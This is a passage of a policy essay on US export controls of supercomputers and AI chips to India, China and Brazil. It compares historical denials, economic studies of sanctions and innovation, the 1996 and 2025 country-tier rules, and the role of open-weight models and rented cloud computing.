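| Large computers for China, 1970s to 1990s | Nuclear warheads and missiles | Embargo, with supervised exceptions | Accepted supervision and built the Galaxy | Under six years | Integrated circuits, peripheral equipment | CoCom's end in 1994, looser limits from 1996 |
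| Intel chips for Tianhe-2, 2015 | Nuclear explosive work | Licence refused | Finished its own accelerator | About three years | Intel accelerators replaced | Upgrade completed without the new Intel chips |
| AI chips for China, from 2022 | Weapons, military planning, surveillance | Most licences refused | Bought permitted chips, rented others abroad, made its own | Factories still behind in 2026 | Many American chips | Partly eased in January 2026, tightened for remote use in November |

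In every case, American officials feared military use of a product that civilians also wanted. They attached conditions about as often as they refused. The older restrictions ended mainly because ordinary computers became as fast as the controlled ones, although Brazil also improved its position by changing its nuclear policy.

### Does denial breed self-reliance?

In *H200*, an essay against the current chip controls, Lewis lists American restrictions that he believes created foreign competitors. For example, Turkey built its own drone industry after the United States refused to sell it drones. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, draws a similar lesson from India's nuclear and space programmes. But a list of countries that built substitutes cannot show how often a denied country builds none, as happened with supercomputers in Brazil.

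Goswami also gets the order of events wrong in his account of Indian supercomputing. He dates the American restrictions to the sanctions that followed India's nuclear tests in May 1998, and writes that India had few supercomputing strengths of its own at the time. By then India had been negotiating over American supercomputers for more than ten years, and C-DAC had already unveiled its fourth PARAM.

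Denial made a country self-reliant only if the buyer would otherwise have bought the foreign product, the refusal caused the domestic programme, the programme's product replaced the foreign one, and the new capacity lasted.

India's civilian buyers clearly would have bought American computers, because they did so whenever they could, as did China's weather service and oil industry. But Washington would hardly have licensed a Cray for China's bomb designers on any terms, so they would have needed the Galaxy even if the United States had treated Chinese oil companies generously.

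The refusals do less to explain why the programmes began. India's aeronautical laboratory started building a parallel computer because its mainframe was too slow, and C-DAC opened after India had signed a deal for a Cray. The Cray talks probably made the Indian effort larger and better funded, but India would have built some parallel computers without them. China started the Galaxy for its weapons programme, and both of China's main processor families were in use years before the 2015 refusal. The clearest example of a refusal speeding up a particular product is the accelerator for Tianhe-2.

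Brazil faced American conditions similar to those placed on India and China, and it already had a protected computer industry, but it did not build a supercomputer. The Indian and Chinese governments were willing to pay for machines that had very few customers. Without a government willing to do this, a buyer that is refused seems to look for another seller.

The home-built machines replaced American ones for some users but not others. The Indian Institute of Science installed an IBM computer after giving up on its Cray, and in early 1998 India's meteorological department was still hoping to buy a new Cray, although it already had a PARAM. India's nuclear laboratory, which could not expect an American licence, built ANUPAM and kept using it. The substitutes mattered most to the users the controls were meant to stop, while many civilian users went back to American suppliers as soon as they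 could.

C-DAC still designs supercomputers more than three decades later, so India kept the engineers and their knowledge of boards, networks and software, but it did not become independent in processors. China developed processors that could power a whole supercomputer, but it spent far more money over a longer period, and much of that spending was for military purposes that had little to do with any one refused sale.

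### What economists have measured

A single country's history cannot show what would have happened without the restrictions. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing Chinese companies affected by American controls with similar companies that were not.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2007 American rule on goods that could help China's armed forces. The government first proposed to cover 77 product categories, then dropped 18 after a review. The economists compared companies that had imported the controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, and followed both groups until 2013.

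| Outcome for importers of controlled products | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Imports of those products from the United States | Down 89.5 per cent |
| Imports of those products from all countries | Down 55.4 per cent |
| Spending on research and development | Up 49.1 per cent |
| Patent applications | Up 41.3 per cent |
| Sales | Down 3.4 per cent |

The affected companies thus became more inventive but also sold slightly less. Patent applications related to the controlled products rose most among their Chinese suppliers, by 361 per cent. The percentage is so high partly because these suppliers had filed very few applications before. The average supplier went from roughly one application in fifty years to one in eleven, an increase of about 0.07 a year.

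The design has some weaknesses. Officials chose the 18 dropped products after considering each one's military use, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold it, so importers of these products may have faced different conditions anyway. When the economists matched companies one by one on size, growth and earlier research to account for this, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The economists also identified the suppliers from 2014 tax records, and some of those companies may have become suppliers only because they had developed a substitute.

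*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite effect for companies on the US Entity List. It compared them with others in the same sector that had similar patent histories. After listing, a company's patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent when patents that later inventors cited often were given more weight.

The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed companies without American partners may even have patented more. The decline was also smaller among companies with many earlier patents.

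Other studies of Chinese companies found increases. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) used data from 2017 to 2022 on companies listed on the mainland stock exchanges, and found that being put on the Entity List raised both patent applications and research spending. *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields* (Chen) reports on a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies between 2010 and 2020, which found that American sanctions raised research spending by 52.9 per cent but also made innovation considerably more expensive.

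Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The 2007 rule restricted goods, while being on the Entity List can also deter research partners. Cao and colleagues counted only full invention patents, while Liu and colleagues also included utility patents, which usually protect smaller improvements. Higher research spending is not necessarily a benefit, because a company may be paying to reinvent something it used to buy.

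However, the two most detailed studies agree on suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones, and Liu and colleagues found much the same among suppliers of controlled goods. Controls seem to hurt companies that depend on American goods or partners and to create business for domestic companies that can replace those goods or partners. Similarly, in India, forecasters and scientists waited for computers while C-DAC received a budget. But the studies' percentages probably do not apply to India and Brazil, which had very few manufacturers that could make substitutes, while China has thousands.

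Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research made companies more productive in the long run. Patents are also an indirect measure of success in this field. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was still limited to a 7-nanometre process in April 2026, while TSMC in Taiwan had moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. SMIC could not buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits.

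### The case for delay

The argument that export controls delay a buyer can hold even if the buyer eventually succeeds. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead over the Soviet Union of about two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for today, cites this estimate. Mountain was judging his own programme, and he said only that the controls contributed to the lead, so they may have accounted for only a small part of it.

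Other assessments of the Cold War controls are more doubtful. The CIA was "consistently bearish" about them, according to a former agency economist quoted in AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, because other countries often did not join in and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc. A Hoover Institution review found no substantial evidence that the controls had much effect, and blamed central planning for the Soviet failure to make use of Western technology. Lind and Mastanduno also think this failure was perhaps the most important cause of the Soviet lag. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* takes the opposite view, that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". The question is hard to settle because the Soviet Union had both the controls and central planning for forty years.

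The delays in the supercomputer cases are easier to measure. They ranged from a little over two years for India's weather computer to about eight years for China's Galaxy, counting from the first Cray-1.

These delays probably did little to slow India's nuclear weapons work, because until May 1998 its bomb designers had data from only one test to check their programs against. By the time they had more data, India had already built several generations of PARAM supercomputers.

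The denials more plausibly delayed work on missiles than on nuclear weapons, because engineers can calculate the air flow around a missile without nuclear tests. The weather centre refused to let missile engineers use its Cray in 1992, which presumably slowed them somewhat, though India's defence laboratories had their own parallel computers by then.

The argument is also stronger for China, which had many nuclear tests to draw on and, in the CIA's view, would have gained from a Cray. But the House Select Committee that in 1999 criticised computer sales to China accepted that designing a nuclear warhead did not require such machines.

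The harm to civilian users is more certain. While the governments negotiated, Indian farmers effectively had no ten-day forecasts. Their loss is hard to quantify, partly because forecasters need time to learn a new model even after the computer arrives.

Scientists outside the weather centre waited longer for a supercomputer. Before PARAM, their fastest computers peaked below 10 MFLOPS. At peak speeds, a calculation that took the weather centre's Cray one day would have taken more than three weeks on one of those machines. Researchers in that position usually simplify the problem or don't attempt it, and that loss does not appear in trade figures.

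Much of the delay under the American system was also accidental. Kuttner, in *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique from about 1990, reports that applications for individual licences took an average of 54 days and one in twenty took more than 100. The government refused only 1 to 2 per cent of applications, and about 90 per cent concerned ordinary trade between Western countries. Kuttner also cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. These figures cover all dual-use goods, but they fit the supercomputer cases, in which the wait for a decision often did more damage than a refusal.

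A delay is most useful if something else changes in the meantime. The delay to IBM's sale was at most a minor cause of Brazil's new nuclear and missile policy, but it meant that Brazil had largely adopted that policy before it could buy fast computers freely. India and China made no such change, so the United States gained only time.

Goswami predicts that the AI chip controls will seriously limit China's chip manufacturing for three to five years, but that by 2030 China will have chips good enough for most civilian and military purposes. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also argues that any gap the controls create is unlikely to last. The manufacturing gap has lasted so far, but the Takshashila Institution points out that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have produced competitive AI models anyway. The controls have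 therefore delayed China's models much less than its chips.

### The rules of 1996 and 2025

The 1996 computer rule and the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule both sorted countries into groups, but they differed in what they counted and in how much they required of buyers and sellers.

| | Computer rule of 1996 | AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Country groups | Four, with India in the third and Brazil in the second | Three, with India and Brazil in the middle one |
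| What the limit counted | The speed of each computer | The total speed of all licensed chips sent to a country over three years |
| Main limit for India | 7,000 MTOPS per computer for civilian buyers | About 50,000 H100 chips, with large exceptions |
| Civilian and military buyers | Separate limits in the third group | One cap for both |
| AI models | No equivalent | Licences for the weights of the most powerful unpublished models |
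| Main burden | Sellers judged their customers and kept records | Sellers applied for licences, and data-centre operators met security and reporting conditions |
| Outcome | Limits raised five times by 2002 | Never enforced, mostly removed in November 2026 |

The 1996 rule limited the performance of each computer but not the number sold, so a buyer could link together any number of computers just below the limit. The Diffusion Rule closed that gap by counting total computing power.

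To do so, the government had to control much more. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a rule that would have determined who could import chips, how many they could import, where they could install them and how they had to protect them.

The 2025 Diffusion Rule also largely dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers. Under the 1996 rule, IBM had to decide whether a research institute in Bangalore counted as a missile developer. That decision would have mattered less under the 2025 rule, since the cap was the same for a hospital and an army contractor. This was simpler for sellers, but an Indian company with no military connections could have been refused chips just because other Indian companies had used up the cap.

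Both rules relied on companies to do much of the checking. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counted 938 proposed exports that sellers had reported under the 1997 notification law. In January 2025 the government extended the checks to factories, so they could begin before an AI chip was made. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that a companion rule required manufacturers such as TSMC to investigate chip designers and packaging companies.

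Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the Trump administration should keep a system of country groups but give better terms to partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Brazil's experience with the 1996 rule supports this to some extent. Brazil moved to the group with the fewest restrictions after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which shows that a published system with stated criteria can reward a change of policy.

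The deals with individual governments that replaced the Diffusion Rule work more like the Cray sale of 1987, when India's access depended on a letter from the president. The law firm Steptoe expected such deals to help the industry grow but also to fragment the controls, making it easier to divert chips to China. A country that negotiates well may get more chips this way than under any general rule, but it will find it harder to plan a data centre because it cannot know in advance what it will be allowed to buy.

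### Where the analogy may fail

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 sequel to the Stanford study, sets out conditions for computer export controls to make sense. Some important military problems must need high-performance computers, some countries of concern must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make them possible to control. AI chips differ from supercomputers mainly in how easy they are to control.

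India's C-DAC built PARAM from processors that almost anyone could buy. The AI controls cover both the chips and the equipment for making them, so a restricted country cannot simply do the same with the best chips.

Lewis replies that buyers got round the old MTOPS limits by combining weaker chips, and that they can do the same now. DeepSeek did something like this. It trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American limits, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H800 had slower links to other chips than the H100, and DeepSeek compensated by reorganising the work among a few thousand H800s.

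But the H800 was still a fast American chip, so DeepSeek's success is stronger evidence of a badly placed limit than of Chinese self-reliance. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023. A company that has to use slower chips needs more of them, more electricity and more time to pass data between them. Lewis's method still works, but it becomes more expensive whenever Washington lowers the limit, which it kept raising in the 1990s.

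Many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies in the world, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). By comparison, each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so AI chips should be easier to control than most nuclear equipment.

But supercomputers in the mid-1980s also came from a similarly small group of American and Japanese companies. The controls on them weakened because cheap microprocessors offered another way to reach the same speed, not because somebody copied the Cray. Goswami suggests that China might get around today's controls in a similar way, with processors based on light or quantum effects. Those technologies are still experimental, whereas the transputer was already on sale when India founded C-DAC.

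Concentration also helps only while the governments involved agree. CoCom's members had good reason to cooperate against the Soviet Union, yet in 1987 American analysts discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold it machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno expect similar trouble over China, because the controls keep expanding and America's allies have more to lose from trading less.

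**The scale of spending.** C-DAC's first budget was nearly twice the reported price of India's Cray, while the IndiaAI Mission's budget is less than a fifth of what xAI spent on hardware for Colossus. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Colossus was the largest system of its time and India's Cray was a small model. Even so, building a competitive system has become much harder for a country of India's means.

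Belfield projected in 2024 that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would require tens of millions of H100-class chips and hundreds of billions of dollars.

One reply is that a country need not match the leaders. PARAM 8000 was useful even though it was only roughly comparable to a nine-year-old Cray design. Lind and Mastanduno make the same point about military technology, where a rival can be dangerous without being the most advanced. Private companies can also add to state spending. The chief executive of the Indian company Yotta has said that India imports 20,000 to 25,000 high-end AI chips a year, worth around $2 billion, according to Rising Kashmir's *The Sovereignty Mirage*. At that value, one year of imports exceeds the IndiaAI Mission's whole budget. But India buys these chips from American companies,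 so they increase its dependence as well as its capacity.

**Open-weight models.** In the early 1990s, Western governments could no longer control the chips for parallel computers, but the best software was still hard to get. AI is almost the reverse, because the best chips are scarce and controlled, while anyone can download the weights of some very capable models. Goswami dates the change to 2023, when the weights Meta had released for LLaMA spread across the internet and nobody could recall them.

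C-DAC had to write its own system software, whereas a country with enough chips can now start with a finished model. This weakens any control that aims to keep AI abilities from a country altogether. But the country still needs chips to run the model for many users, and far more to train a new one. It also depends on companies continuing to publish their best work, and they may stop for commercial reasons or because their government tells them to.

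In the 1980s, scientists who needed a supercomputer usually had to have one in their own country, whereas today a company can rent AI chips in a data centre abroad. Early in 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cited such remote access as a weakness of the American controls. The rule of November 2026 has since restricted it for large Chinese customers, but Indian companies can still rent chips freely.

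Renting computing power makes a refusal to export chips less harmful to the buyer but gives the supplier more control. Cray needed staff in New Delhi to guard one machine, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer remotely. Lewis describes the same trade-off in satellites, where the United States preferred to sell pictures rather than the satellites that took them. After the United States cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, *The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, warned that "the landlord can change the locks."

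When India wanted a supercomputer in 1986, the only real alternative to the United States was Japan, which coordinated its sales with Washington. China now makes AI chips and has no such arrangement. If it could supply them in large numbers, American refusals would be much less effective, as Goswami expects them to become in time.

For now, China seems to have few chips to spare for foreign buyers, though its companies are catching up on some components. They already make HBM2, an older generation of the fast memory that AI chips need, and had announced plans to ship the next generation by 2026. But an Indian company that can still buy from Nvidia may not want a chip that is good enough for a Chinese company with no alternative.

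India has also found a partner in the Gulf. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Emirati company G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi agreed to build an AI supercomputer in India with Cerebras, an American chip company. Its planned speed is 8 exaflops (8 billion GFLOPS), equal to about 8,000 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. Unlike the Japanese companies that offered India a computer of their own in 1986, the Emirati partners will rely on American technology, which Washington can restrict.
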